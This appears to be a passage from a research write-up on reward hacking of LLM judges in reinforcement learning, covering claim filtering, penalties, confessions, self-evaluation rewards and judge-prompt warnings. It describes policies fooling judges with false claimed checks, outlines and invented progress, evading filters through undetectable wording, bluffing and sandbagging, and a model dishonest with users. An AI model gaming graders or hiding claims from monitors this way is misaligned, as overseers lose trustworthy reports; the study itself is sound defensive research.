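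The full method wrongly credited 18.0% of criteria on adversarial responses. The rate was 21.4% for verifiable criteria and 13.7% for fuzzy ones, so extraction did worse than ordinary judging on these responses. On plausible wrong answers it did better, with 3.2% against 8.7%. These comparisons are rough because the two sets of criteria test different things. But the extractor still reads the whole response to identify the value it gives, and if the text strongly implies an answer, the extractor may supply the value itself. One of the three adversarial patterns relies on a claimed check, which asserts that a derivation confirms the expected result without stating that result. The published rate combines all three patterns.

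Yu and colleagues also trained policies on the reward, but they trained none with the image or the correct values visible, so the effect of hiding them during training is unknown. They compared RLR3 with a reward that checks only the final answer. Starting from a model that averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks, they trained for 1,000 steps on each of three datasets:

| Training data | Final answer only | RLR3 |
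|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

These averages come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same benchmarks, which inflates the scores of both methods. On many benchmarks, the policy trained on final answers improved early and then stalled or got worse, while the RLR3 policy kept its gains for longer.

The final-answer reward discards more of the response than RLR3 does, so comparing them also gives some evidence about what is lost by removing text before grading. The policies did better when the reward covered intermediate facts and reasoning steps, even though a judge then read the whole response for some criteria. This is only weak evidence that the discarded text was worth grading, because the two rewards differ in several other ways, including how they combine scores.

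### What removal does to the gradient

Even a perfect filter would not train the policy to stop making claims. If one of eight equally good responses in a group contains a claim, all eight get the same score once the filter deletes the claim. Every advantage is then zero, so the update neither reinforces nor discourages the claim.

When the responses differ in quality, a claim can still gain from appearing in the best response of its group, but such accidents cancel on average. Let *s* be the substance of a response and *c* whatever the policy writes after it, which may be a claim or nothing. With a perfect filter, the advantage *A*(*s*) depends only on the substance. The policy writes *c* after *s* with probability π(*c* | *s*), and each update moves the model's parameters in the direction *A*(*s*) × ∇ log π(*c* | *s*), where ∇ stands for the gradient. For a given substance, the average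 over all possible endings is

*A*(*s*) × Σ π(*c* | *s*) ∇ log π(*c* | *s*) = *A*(*s*) × ∇ Σ π(*c* | *s*) = *A*(*s*) × ∇ 1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all the endings always add up to 1.

The result has exceptions. A claim that comes before the substance can change what the policy writes next, and the filter cannot undo that. Yu and colleagues give no reward to responses over a maximum length, and under such a rule a response that a claim pushes past the limit loses its reward even if the judge never sees the claim. Claims can also become more or less common along with the kind of answer they accompany. In Wang and colleagues' runs, self-praise was at first rarer in successful responses, so training on a filtered score might have reduced it slightly.

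Apart from such effects, the policy keeps making claims about as often as before. If a developer adds a filter halfway through a run, after the claim has spread to every response, the responses will probably still contain it at the end. A KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the starting model, but that model may have made claims too.

Filtering self-assessments and claimed checks out of the judge's copy leaves them in the response that users read. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Whatever the cause, filtering what the judge sees would not correct such a habit. The developer could also filter the text that users see, but the filter's errors would then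 delete caveats that people need.

### Removal or a penalty

A developer who wants claims to become rarer can lower the score whenever the filter finds one. Unlike removal, this penalty can undo an established habit of making claims. If seven of eight otherwise equal responses contain the claim, the one without it gets an advantage of +2.65.

The filter's mistakes also affect what the policy learns. If a classifier mistakes an honest caveat for self-advocacy and the caveat is removed, the policy loses only the credit the judge might have given for it. A penalty would also lower the response's score, so the policy is likely to stop admitting doubts.

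A penalty also makes it more profitable to avoid detection. Suppose a claim adds 0.15 to the score when it reaches the judge, and the filter deletes every claim it detects. Under removal, that is all that happens. Under a penalty, the developer also subtracts 0.15 for each detected claim. The average effect on the score is then:

| What the policy writes | Removal | Removal plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
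| No claim | 0 | 0 |
| A claim in wording that the filter catches 95% of the time | +0.0075 | −0.135 |
| A claim in wording that the filter never catches | +0.15 | +0.15 |

The easily detected wording lowers reward under the penalty but still raises it slightly under removal. However, switching from that wording to the undetectable one raises reward by 0.285 under the penalty, twice the 0.1425 under removal.

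Research on chains of thought suggests that this incentive affects what models write. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) used three methods to obtain models whose reasoning was harder to monitor, including training against a monitor. They then rewarded reasoning that was informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three cases. They did not study claims in responses, but a penalty on claims creates the same kind of pressure to write text that the detector misses.

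### How a policy could get around a filter

Removal creates less of that pressure than a penalty does, but it still creates some whenever the filter has gaps. A filter that misses 5% of claims at random works better than cutting the judge's bonus twentyfold. Under GRPO, if one response in a group makes a claim and the responses are otherwise equal, it gets an advantage of 2.65 however small the bonus is. The filter removes that advantage 95% of the time, which lowers the average to 0.13.

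A filter's misses usually depend on wording rather than chance. Wording that always gets past the filter keeps its full advantage with the judge. As training makes that wording more common, the filter's catch rate on older responses becomes misleading, just as a judge's false-positive rate can.

A policy can also get around the filter by putting the claim in the same sentence as the substance, for instance by mentioning the calendar in the middle of the count. The filter must then either delete the count along with the claim or let the claim through. Deleting the sentence lowers the score, which penalizes mixing the two but also penalizes honest explanations of how the policy reached a result. A rewriting model could separate the claim from the substance, though it would have to decide which words describe real work. Some wrong answers persuade the judge without making any such claims, so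 a filter has nothing to remove.

There is little evidence that policies adapt in these ways when claims are removed before grading. The closest comes from runs by Lyu and colleagues in which a rule blocked one type of empty assertion and another type soon replaced it. But the rule rejected the whole response, so it worked more like a penalty, and the researchers had planted the replacement in the policy beforehand. The runs show that training can shift a policy from a blocked claim to one already available to it, but not that a policy will find new wordings on its own.

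A developer can check whether the filter is missing claims during training by having the judge score a sample of responses before and after filtering. The difference shows how much the deleted text added to the score. If the difference shrinks while a reference judge finds as many claims as before in the filtered responses, the filter is probably missing some.

A narrow search found no experiment that trains one policy with claims removed before grading and another without removal, so the effect of removal during training may be unmeasured. The nearest case is *RecurSE* (2026), in which the model being trained is itself a judge. It grades responses against a rubric, and a copy of it then grades its reasoning to supply the reward. The copy could repeat tokens from the verdict it was supposed to check, which inflated the reward. Separating the copy's score from those tokens prevented this.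 The verdict resembles a self-assessment in that the trained model writes it and the grader can adopt it, but a verdict is much easier to isolate than a claim in the middle of a paragraph.

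## Can self-assessments be rewarded for accuracy instead of removed?

If a filter removes self-assessments before grading, training does nothing to make them accurate. Accurate ones are useful because a model that points out a doubtful step in a long proof or research summary could save a reader hours of checking. Without training, a model's self-assessments may be poor. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to declare the proof correct even when a separate judge easily found flaws.

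The alternative is to have the policy write its self-assessment as a separate output, and to reward that output for being true.

### Scoring the answer and the self-assessment apart

Suppose the policy answers the date question with 74, which is wrong, and then adds either "This answer is correct" or "I probably miscounted April". Let a judge that reads everything together accept the wrong answer 30% of the time with the assurance and 5% of the time with the admission. If it sees neither sentence, it accepts the answer 10% of the time. Finally, let a judge that scores only the truth of the self-assessment credit the false assurance 30% of the time and the true admission 90% of the time. With a reward of 1 for each acceptance, the expected rewards are:

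| What the judge scores | Wrong answer, confident | Wrong answer, honest |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and self-assessment together | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Answer alone | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Truth of the self-assessment | 0.30 | 0.90 |

When the judge reads the answer and self-assessment together, the admission lowers the policy's reward by 0.25, so training makes admissions rarer. Scoring them separately keeps the self-assessment from affecting the answer's score, and the admission then receives 0.60 more reward than the assurance.

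The judge in this example accepts 30% of false assurances. Honesty still earns more reward on average, because the judge accepts true admissions more often than false assurances. If the reverse were true, separate scoring would train the policy to lie.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: a proof with a graded self-evaluation

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which no program can check. They first trained a judge on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound but with minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fatally flawed. The judge had to list the problems it found in a proof and predict the mathematicians' score. Its reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s′* was its prediction and *s* was the mathematicians' score.

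Under this reward, the judge could still give a flawed proof the right low score while citing errors that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the judge's analyses too, and used the grades to train a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the cited problems exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the first judge's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade of the first judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its score predictions stayed as accurate. Because the meta-verifier gave those grades, some of the rise may come from analyses that it grades higher but that are no more accurate. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) later used a similar reward to train its judge of proofs.

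After this preparation, the policy learned to write a proof followed by a self-evaluation in the judge's format, ending with a score for its own proof. The judge scores the proof without the self-evaluation and then grades the self-evaluation. If the response has the required format, the reward is

reward = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s′* − *s*|) × *m*,

where *s* is now the judge's score for the proof, *s′* the policy's own score, and *m* the quality of the policy's analysis, from 0 to 1. For a faultless analysis (*m* = 1), the formula gives:

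| Judge's score for the proof | Policy scores itself 1 | Policy scores itself 0.5 | Policy scores itself 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A policy with a worthless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if its self-assessment rates the proof as worthless, and nothing if it rates the proof as correct. A correct proof still earns much more, so a policy that finds an error does best to fix it before finishing.

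As graded by human experts, the model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human participant scored 90. It used an extensive search that started from 64 proofs per problem, ran 64 analyses on each proof, and revised the proofs for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues trained no comparison model without the self-evaluation term, so it is unknown how much the term contributed to these results.

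A test on problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad bears more directly on self-assessment. The policy made 32 attempts at each problem and revised each attempt up to seven times. The final version of the training judge rated the attempts the policy scored highest as much better than its average attempt. Because that judge measured quality, the result shows that the policy learned to predict its judge, including any errors the judge makes.

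Those errors matter because the reward compares the self-evaluation with the judge's score rather than with the truth. Suppose a proof contains an error that the judge misses, so that *s* = 1. A policy that detects the error and scores itself 0 gets a reward of 0.76. If it does not report the error and scores itself 1, it gets 1.00.

Shao and colleagues responded by repeatedly retraining the judge on the policy's new proofs. They collected many independent analyses of each proof and used meta-verification to confirm or reject the problems found. The lowest score with enough confirmed analyses became the label, and a proof got a label of 1 if no analysis found a genuine problem. This procedure replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds, and its labels agreed well with expert opinion in spot checks. But if every analysis misses an error, the flawed proof enters the training data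 labeled as correct. The policy kept training against the reward, but Shao and colleagues don't report false-positive rates or the gap between the judge's scores and the proofs' actual correctness over the course of training. Their results therefore can't show whether the judge became easier to fool.

### Easy ways to be accurate

A policy can also raise the accuracy of its self-assessments without learning to assess anything, by writing answers that are easy to assess. In DeepSeek's formula, the weights discourage this. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt at a hard problem succeeds, and let the policy, expecting failure, score itself 0. Its expected reward with *m* = 1 is

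0.76*p* + 0.24(1 − *p*) = 0.24 + 0.52*p*,

which is always more than the 0.24 it would get for a deliberately bad proof with an honest label. With the two weights reversed, the deliberately bad proof would pay better. Even with the actual weights, there may be an opening on problems that the policy almost never solves, because an obvious failure is easier to analyze well. If a real attempt earns *m* = 0.8 and an obvious failure earns 1, deliberate failure pays better when *p* is below about 8%.

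In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of collapse in a related setting. They trained one model both to write programs and to score pairs of its own programs for correctness, using test suites to determine which programs were correct. When training included pairs of two wrong programs, the model could start writing empty programs, which it easily recognized as wrong. They prevented this by using only pairs with at least one correct program.

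Singh and colleagues also found that the model learned to give every program a score of 0.5. Their reward for a score *v*, when the truth *y* is 0 or 1, was 1 − |*v* − *y*|, the same form that DeepSeek uses. Under this rule, a score of 0.5 always gets a reward of 0.5, while a score of 0 or 1 gets an average reward equal to the probability that it is right. A model that can't yet tell good programs from bad ones therefore gains nothing by scoring them 0 or 1. They solved the problem by rewarding only scores within 0.2 of the truth.

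With both fixes and the same budget of eight outputs per problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote correct programs more often than a version trained only to write them, by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points on three benchmarks. Training a model to assess its work therefore need not make the work worse. But Singh and colleagues could judge correctness almost perfectly by running test suites, and a developer who relies on a language-model judge can't.

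Neither reward trains the policy to report how sure it is. If the policy has a 60% chance of being right, then under the DeepSeek form, ignoring the factor *m*, a verdict of 1 gets an average reward of 0.6, while a verdict of 0.6 gets only 0.52. A developer who wants honest probabilities could use 1 − (*v* − *y*)² as the reward instead, since its expected value is highest when *v* equals the actual chance of being right.

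### Confessions: a report with its own reward

DeepSeek adds the two scores into one reward, which reinforces the proof and the self-evaluation together. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a stricter separation. After the policy has answered, another message asks it for a report, called a confession. The report lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, explains whether the answer followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate judge scores the report for completeness and accuracy, and training applies that score only to the text of the report. A policy that cheated therefore keeps whatever reward its answer received and gets a second reward for admitting the cheating.

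OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way on a fairly small scale. It then tested the model on tasks it had designed to provoke invented facts, broken instructions, cheating on tests and scheming (covertly pursuing other goals). These tasks were unlike those in training. An evaluator judged whether each response complied and whether the model confessed to any violation. On average across the evaluations, the model broke an instruction without confessing in 4.4% of cases.

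OpenAI defines the 4.4% as a share of all responses, so the share of violations that go unadmitted depends on how common violations are. If the model violated instructions in half of its responses, it failed to admit 8.8% of its violations. If it violated them in a fifth of its responses, it failed to admit 22%. OpenAI attributes almost all of the misses to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions can't help in those cases, because a policy that sincerely believes in 74 doesn't know there is anything to admit.

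*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's reports from before and after a newer training run. The reports changed little when the model had done nothing wrong, but when it had misbehaved, training mostly turned statements that it was unsure into explicit statements that it had failed an objective. This makes the reports more useful, but it's weak evidence of greater honesty, because a more thorough or more decisive model would show the same change. The reports appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, but most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

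### When the policy can fool the judge

OpenAI also trained a policy with a deliberately weak judge, which supplied the reward for both the answers and the confessions. The tasks specified how many words each sentence should have, and the judge was bad at counting. The policy learned to state the required counts next to sentences that didn't match them, and these claimed checks misled the judge. As training continued, the judge's verdicts on the answers became less accurate, and a stronger evaluator found that the answers got worse.

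In this continued-training test, the policy visibly exploited the weak judge in its answers, yet its confessions became more honest under the same judge. By the end of training, it admitted to nearly 100% of its violations. The test covers only one type of task, though, and admissions in that task are particularly easy to confirm. Once a report points to a sentence with the wrong number of words, the judge has to count the words in that sentence alone.

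Barak and colleagues give an example of why a policy might cheat on a task and then admit it. On a hard programming problem, an honest solution might pass the tests 10% of the time and a cheat might fool the judge 50% of the time, so cheating earns more reward on average. Denying this in the confession might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But the policy can show exactly how it cheated, and if that evidence convinces the judge more than 50% of the time, admitting it earns more reward on average than denying it.

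The argument is weaker for violations that are hard to explain or that the judge would never suspect. Suppose a policy's report admits several minor faults but omits a subtle one. If the judge would notice the omission 2% of the time, but would misunderstand a truthful explanation and mark it down 10% of the time, the policy does better by omitting the fault. The reward also has to cover omissions explicitly, or a long list of trivial faults could earn as much as one serious admission.

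### How much to pay for an admission

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied these rewards in a simpler setting, where models judged whether a program was correct. A model received a fixed reward *b* for the verdict "correct", which wasn't checked, and a reward *r* for the verdict "buggy" if it supplied an input on which the program failed. On a buggy program, the verdict "correct" is a bluff that is always rewarded, much like a denial that the judge can't disprove. The verdict "buggy" resembles an admission with evidence. If the model's evidence is valid with probability *p*, the honest verdict receives an average reward of *pr*, so training should favor it when *pr* is greater than *b*.

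They tested this on two code models, on logic puzzles, and on mathematics problems where the reward paid a fixed amount for "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended in bluffing, but runs below 1 collapsed into it unless training improved the model's evidence fast enough to prevent this. In one logic task, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations could still recover the truth after the collapse, which suggests that the model was bluffing rather than ignorant.

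Raising *r* much further causes the opposite error. One code model found valid failing inputs 73.5% of the time before training, so with *b* = 1, honesty requires *r* to exceed about 1.36. At a ratio of 2, or *r* ≈ 2.7, both code models recognized correct programs about as often as before training. At a ratio of 3, or *r* ≈ 4.1, they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. Too large a reward for confessions could likewise teach a policy to confess to violations it never committed, which would also undermine the honest caveats that readers need.

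Runs slightly above the threshold first moved toward bluffing and only later recovered. On code, honest verdicts almost disappeared before the recovery. A developer who stopped such a test early would therefore discard a reward that works. Bottman and Oblomkov's models had fewer than four billion parameters and judged supplied programs rather than their own answers, so the exact thresholds are unlikely to carry over to confessions.

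### What the answer still contains

Confession training leaves self-advocacy in the answer. In the word-count experiment, the policy's answers still contained false counts, and it disclosed this only in a report that users might never see. Separate scoring therefore needs another defense for the answer, such as removing claims before grading or having the judge count the words.

If a developer used the confession as that defense, by lowering the answer's reward whenever the policy admits a violation, the policy would again get more reward by not admitting violations, as it does under a judge that reads both texts together. A developer can avoid this by using confessions to find weaknesses in the judge instead. In the word-count task, confessions would show that the judge accepts stated counts without checking them, and the developer could then give it a program that counts words.

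Even when the answer and the confession are rewarded separately, confession training changes the weights that also produce the answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that this could in theory make the answers worse. It instead trains honest reports in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that stays switched off while the model writes its answer.

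## Does telling the judge to ignore claims work?

To protect the answer's score, a developer can start by adding one sentence to the judge's prompt, telling the judge to give a response no credit for calling itself correct. This leaves the response, the rubric and the training algorithm unchanged. Because the judge still reads everything, this defense can't delete a caveat by mistake, as a filter can, but it works only if the judge follows the instruction.

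*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes such an instruction in the prompt for its monitor, a model that rates from 0 to 10 how strongly a response shows reward hacking. The prompt tells the monitor not to take comments and explanations in the response at face value and to "focus on what the response actually does, not what it claims to do."

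That distinction is easy to apply to a program, because code does something when it runs. A written answer consists only of statements, so the judge has to decide which are steps in the solution and which only describe it. For the date question, the judge would have to award the 0.3 for a second method if the response counts the days month by month, but not if it only mentions a calendar.

A developer can also require the judge to quote the passage that meets each criterion it marks as met. A program can then check that the passage appears in the response.

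### Regrading a policy that had learned to make claims

The fullest test of both instructions is in *OPD Before RL*, the study in which claims of rubric compliance spread through a training run. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on RubricHub Science, a set of science questions with rubrics. The training judge, Qwen3-32B, marked each criterion true or false without explanation, and its prompt did not mention claims.

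They prepared the policy for reinforcement learning in two ways. In one, they fine-tuned it on complete answers written by a larger model, the teacher. In the other, on-policy distillation, the policy wrote its own answers and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave each next token.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a phrase search flagged 75.2% of the fine-tuned policy's responses and 1.7% of the distilled policy's. It looked for phrases that refer to the rubric or describe the response as correct, well structured or long enough. In one pair of responses to the same question, the fine-tuned policy got a perfect score for announcing a derivation, while the distilled policy wrote out formulas and got 0.648.

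Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses with a new prompt. They told it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content. Afterwards, they withdrew credit wherever the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

| | Fine-tuned on teacher answers | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
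| Original mean score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| After regrading, before checking quotations | 0.422 | – |
| After checking quotations | 0.404 | 0.889 |

Changing the prompt thus removed about half of the credit the judge had given the fine-tuned policy. Qwen3-32B could evidently detect much of the missing content, but the ordinary prompt hadn't led it to check for it. The means cover all 4,096 responses, but only the 3,082 flagged ones were regraded, so the average regraded response lost about 0.57.

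Checking the quotations lowered the mean by only 0.018. A program can confirm that a quoted passage appears in the response, but the claim appears there too, so quoting it passes the check. For example, "I went through the days again on a calendar" is an accurate quotation, and only the judge can decide that it isn't a second method.

Requiring quotations may still have mattered a good deal, because that instruction was already in the prompt when the score fell to 0.422. A judge that has to find a passage for every criterion probably reads more closely than one that only lists verdicts. Wang and colleagues didn't regrade the responses with either instruction alone, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

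The distilled policy's small loss is only weak evidence that the new prompt is harmless to honest answers, because only 1.7% of the policy's responses were regraded. Even if all of those had dropped to zero, the mean would have fallen by at most 0.017. It fell by 0.005, or roughly 0.3 per regraded response, and nobody knows how much of that was deserved. A better test would apply the new prompt to a random sample of responses without claims and measure how much correct credit they lose.

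Grading only flagged responses also leaves errors in the other direction. Responses that made claims in wording the phrase search missed kept their original scores, so 0.404 may still be too high.

The main limit is that Wang and colleagues tested the stricter prompt only on fixed responses, which the policy had written for the old prompt, and never used it as the training reward. By step 600, all eight responses to a question had full rubric credit in 41.2% of the groups, so the rubric score no longer favored any response in those groups. The stricter prompt would probably restore score differences in many of them and penalize empty claims. Training with it could push the policy toward real derivations, or toward other text that the judge mistakes for them.

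### Two verdicts for each criterion

For their final comparison of training methods, Wang and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a more elaborate prompt. This judge graded every response to a held-out set of questions, so the result didn't depend on searching for phrases.

The judge gives two verdicts on each criterion. The first is whether an ordinary grader would mark it as met. The second, which the paper calls shortcut-aware, is whether it is still met when the judge ignores text meant to earn credit without supplying substance. The developer can compare the verdicts to see how much credit depended on such text.

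The prompt lists the kinds of text to disregard:

- remarks aimed at the grader
- unsupported assurances of quality
- plans that the response never carries out
- wording copied from the criterion without the explanation it asks for
- padding

The instruction also protects honest writing. The judge must not penalize headings, summaries, completed derivations, ordinary mistakes or weak prose, or disregard real evidence because of an assurance elsewhere in the response. Criteria with negative weights keep their usual meaning. Otherwise a judge that dismissed a passage as a shortcut might also cancel the penalty for a harmful statement in it.

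The judge may withdraw credit only if it classifies the response as a confirmed case and is highly confident. Doubtful cases keep their credit.

The judge receives the response with numbered lines, and a script checks that each quotation exactly matches part of the cited line, including punctuation and spacing. This catches quotations that the judge has invented or paraphrased. But when a criterion concerns the response as a whole, such as whether it is well organized, the judge may cite the whole response and quote nothing, so the script has nothing to check. Assurances about organization and completeness are aimed at these criteria.

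With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini's scores for the two kinds of policy on RubricHub Science differed much less than Qwen3-32B's had. At 7 billion parameters, the fine-tuned policy scored 0.815 and the distilled one 0.829. At 3 billion, they scored 0.682 and 0.735. In Qwen3-32B's regrading, the scores were 0.404 and 0.889. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because the responses, the judge and the prompt all differed, but the rule about confirmed cases may explain part of the discrepancy. The rule keeps honest responses from being wrongly penalized, but it also lets a policy keep any score it gained from less obvious claims.

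### Outlines instead of answers

In a separate run, Wang and colleagues changed the prompt for the teacher that wrote the fine-tuning data. The original prompt asked the teacher to maximize the rubric score, and the new one asked only for a complete answer that used the rubric. After reinforcement learning, the policy trained on this data got undeserved credit in a different way, by writing outlines that listed what an answer should discuss without discussing it. The judge gave one of these outlines full marks.

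To find responses that gave instructions in place of the requested content, the researchers flagged those with at least five bullet points that began with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide". By step 896 the rule flagged 42.6% of responses. Qwen3-32B regraded the flagged responses under a prompt that required evidence of the requested content. This lowered the policy's mean score across all responses from 0.677 to 0.362, an average drop of about 0.74 per flagged response. Some of the flagged responses may have been legitimate, because a user who asks for a procedure should get a list of instructions.

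An outline may contain no claims about its own quality, so an instruction that mentions only claims of correctness wouldn't cover it. The two-verdict prompt covers outlines because it lists plans that are never carried out. But such a list covers only exploits its writers have already seen. Requiring the content itself is broader, because it applies to any text that omits it.

### How the fine-tuning data may have planted the habit

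Wang and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned policy picked up its claims from the teacher. The teacher saw the rubric with its weights and was instructed to score as high as possible without mentioning the rubric. Its answers may still have contained assurances of compliance. The policy learned to reproduce complete answers, including any assurances. During reinforcement learning, the judge mistook the assurances for evidence and rewarded them.

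Fine-tuning would have raised exposure, which Lyu and colleagues measure as the share of responses that contain a claim, so reinforcement learning had claims to amplify from the first steps.

Distillation gives less opportunity for this. The policy writes a response without seeing the rubric. At each position, a teacher that can see the rubric assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training moves the policy's probabilities toward the teacher's for the 256 tokens the teacher rates most likely. The policy never has to reproduce a whole answer that the teacher wrote. Distillation could still pass on the habit, because a teacher that tends to close answers with an assurance will assign a high probability to the first words of an assurance when the policy reaches that point.

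The account is plausible, and Wang and colleagues propose it cautiously. The run with outlines fits it, because a different prompt for the teacher led to a different exploit. Wang and colleagues also cite studies in which training a model on documents about reward hacking affected its later behavior. But they don't report how many of the teacher's answers contained claims, or how often claims appeared in a policy trained with reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first. Either figure would help show whether the fine-tuning data was responsible.

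The distilled policy still made few claims after 600 steps of continued training against a judge that had no instruction about them. The same judge and number of steps led the fine-tuned policy to make claims in most responses. The distilled policy didn't lose quality either. Under the two-verdict prompt, it beat the fine-tuned policy in every comparison, for example by 0.673 to 0.607 on HealthBench at 7 billion parameters.

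This defense changes what the policy tends to write but leaves the judge as easy to fool as before. The search flagged 1.7% of responses, which is enough for training to reinforce, and in the CHERRL experiments self-praise took over only after step 450. The distilled policy might therefore have changed later. The method also needs a stronger model as the teacher and a rubric for every training question.

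### What a warning costs honest responses

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested a warning on judges that decide whether a web agent, a model that carries out tasks in a browser, completed its task. The judge sees the agent's actions, screenshots of the pages and the agent's written reasoning. The researchers rewrote only the reasoning in 800 recorded attempts. In the most effective rewrite, the agent reports progress it hasn't made, such as having selected the right date when the screenshot shows another. These reports work like claimed checks, except that the judge has the evidence to refute them.

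They then gave the judges a prompt with an explicit warning against trusting the agent's reasoning. The table shows how many percentage points the invented progress added to the false-positive rate:

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 | 32 |

The warning removed 60% of the effect for the two judges that were least affected without it, a third for GPT-4o, and only a ninth for Pixtral-12B. It was therefore least effective for the judges that needed it most. A developer can't identify those judges from their accuracy on the original reasoning, because judges with similar accuracy differed widely in how much the rewritten reasoning misled them.

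*Gaming the Judge* also reports that more robust judges often recognized fewer of the attempts that had actually succeeded. In training, those attempts would receive less reward than they should. This may particularly affect an honest policy. If the policy did check its work and says so, a judge prompted to distrust such reports may also doubt the rest of the response.

Signal detection theory offers a way to tell a judge that has become more discerning from one that has merely become stricter. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, used it to study judges that assess answers to questions about images. From the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and the share of correct answers that it rejects, they calculate two quantities:

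discriminability = *z*(wrong answers rejected) − *z*(correct answers rejected)

criterion = ½ × [*z*(wrong answers rejected) + *z*(correct answers rejected)]

The function *z* converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. Discriminability measures how well the judge separates wrong answers from correct ones. A lower criterion means the judge accepts both kinds of answer more readily.

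Across 14 judges, adding an ordinary explanation to an answer lowered the rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for correct ones. The explanations made the judges more lenient, lowering the criterion by 0.39 on average, but did not clearly change their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discriminability).

Suppose a warning only moves the criterion back up by 0.4. By the formulas, a judge with the average rates would then reject about 45% of wrong answers, up from 30%, and about 23% of correct answers, up from 13%. A useful instruction has to raise discriminability, the judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. This warning doesn't, but a developer who counted only the wrong answers would call it a success.

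Cai and colleagues tried cautionary instructions among other remedies and found that the protection was limited and varied from judge to judge. Their other results suggest why. Specific reasons for the wrong answer misled the judges, while explanations with no content specific to the question made them slightly stricter. Across 41 rhetorical techniques, the amount of rhetoric did not correlate with the drop in rejections.

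These explanations argue for an answer instead of praising it, so they fall outside self-advocacy as long as they don't claim that the answer was checked. But a policy that can no longer earn credit with bare assurances could learn to give such explanations instead. Telling the judge to ignore assurances or a confident tone wouldn't help much then, because the judge would have to compare the stated reasons with the image.

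### Four prompts in the training loop

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained policies against different judge prompts, which *OPD Before RL* did not do. Their task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, given 2, 3, 5 and 7, the player can reach 19 with (7 × 3) − 2.

Qwen2.5-7B served as both policy and judge, and the judge's weights stayed fixed throughout. The judge received the puzzle and the text the policy wrote between answer tags, and returned "correct" or "incorrect". The setup therefore combined the instruction to ignore claims with the removal of everything outside the tags. A program also checked the solutions, but only to audit the judge.

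The researchers revised the prompt in four successive versions to reduce false positives. The first ones were simple, and the last, designed to prevent reward hacking, was the most explicit. They trained a policy against each version and tracked the true-negative rate, which is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects (1 minus the false-positive rate).

Early in training, the true-negative rate approached its maximum under all four prompts. Under the three less explicit prompts, the policy then found answers that fooled the judge, so the rate dropped substantially and the judge's average reward diverged from the true average. Under the most explicit prompt, the rate stayed high, and the policy improved by about 20% over its starting point, roughly as much as a policy trained on the program's verdicts.

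All four prompts would have looked excellent in a test on a fixed set of the early answers. It took continued training to show that only one of them kept working.

The fourth prompt's success is encouraging, but Countdown solutions are unusually easy to check. The judge only has to confirm that a solution uses the right numbers and work out one short expression, and a prompt can spell out that entire check. For medical advice or a scientific derivation, a prompt can tell the judge to require evidence but can't list every step needed to assess it. Even in mathematics, spelling out the check doesn't always work. In Zhou's experiments, judges told to recompute the answer still accepted most wrong answers.

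Simonds and colleagues also mention exploits other than self-praise, such as deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, which the policy could place inside the answer tags. They had refined the prompt on this same task, so the result shows only that it withstood one small policy during one experiment. A stronger policy or a longer run might have found a way around it.

Training can help even when the judge makes mistakes. On a set of simple integration problems, the same judge accepted about 10% of incorrect solutions and rejected about 10% of correct ones. Its false-positive rate rose slowly during training, but the policy kept getting better at integration.

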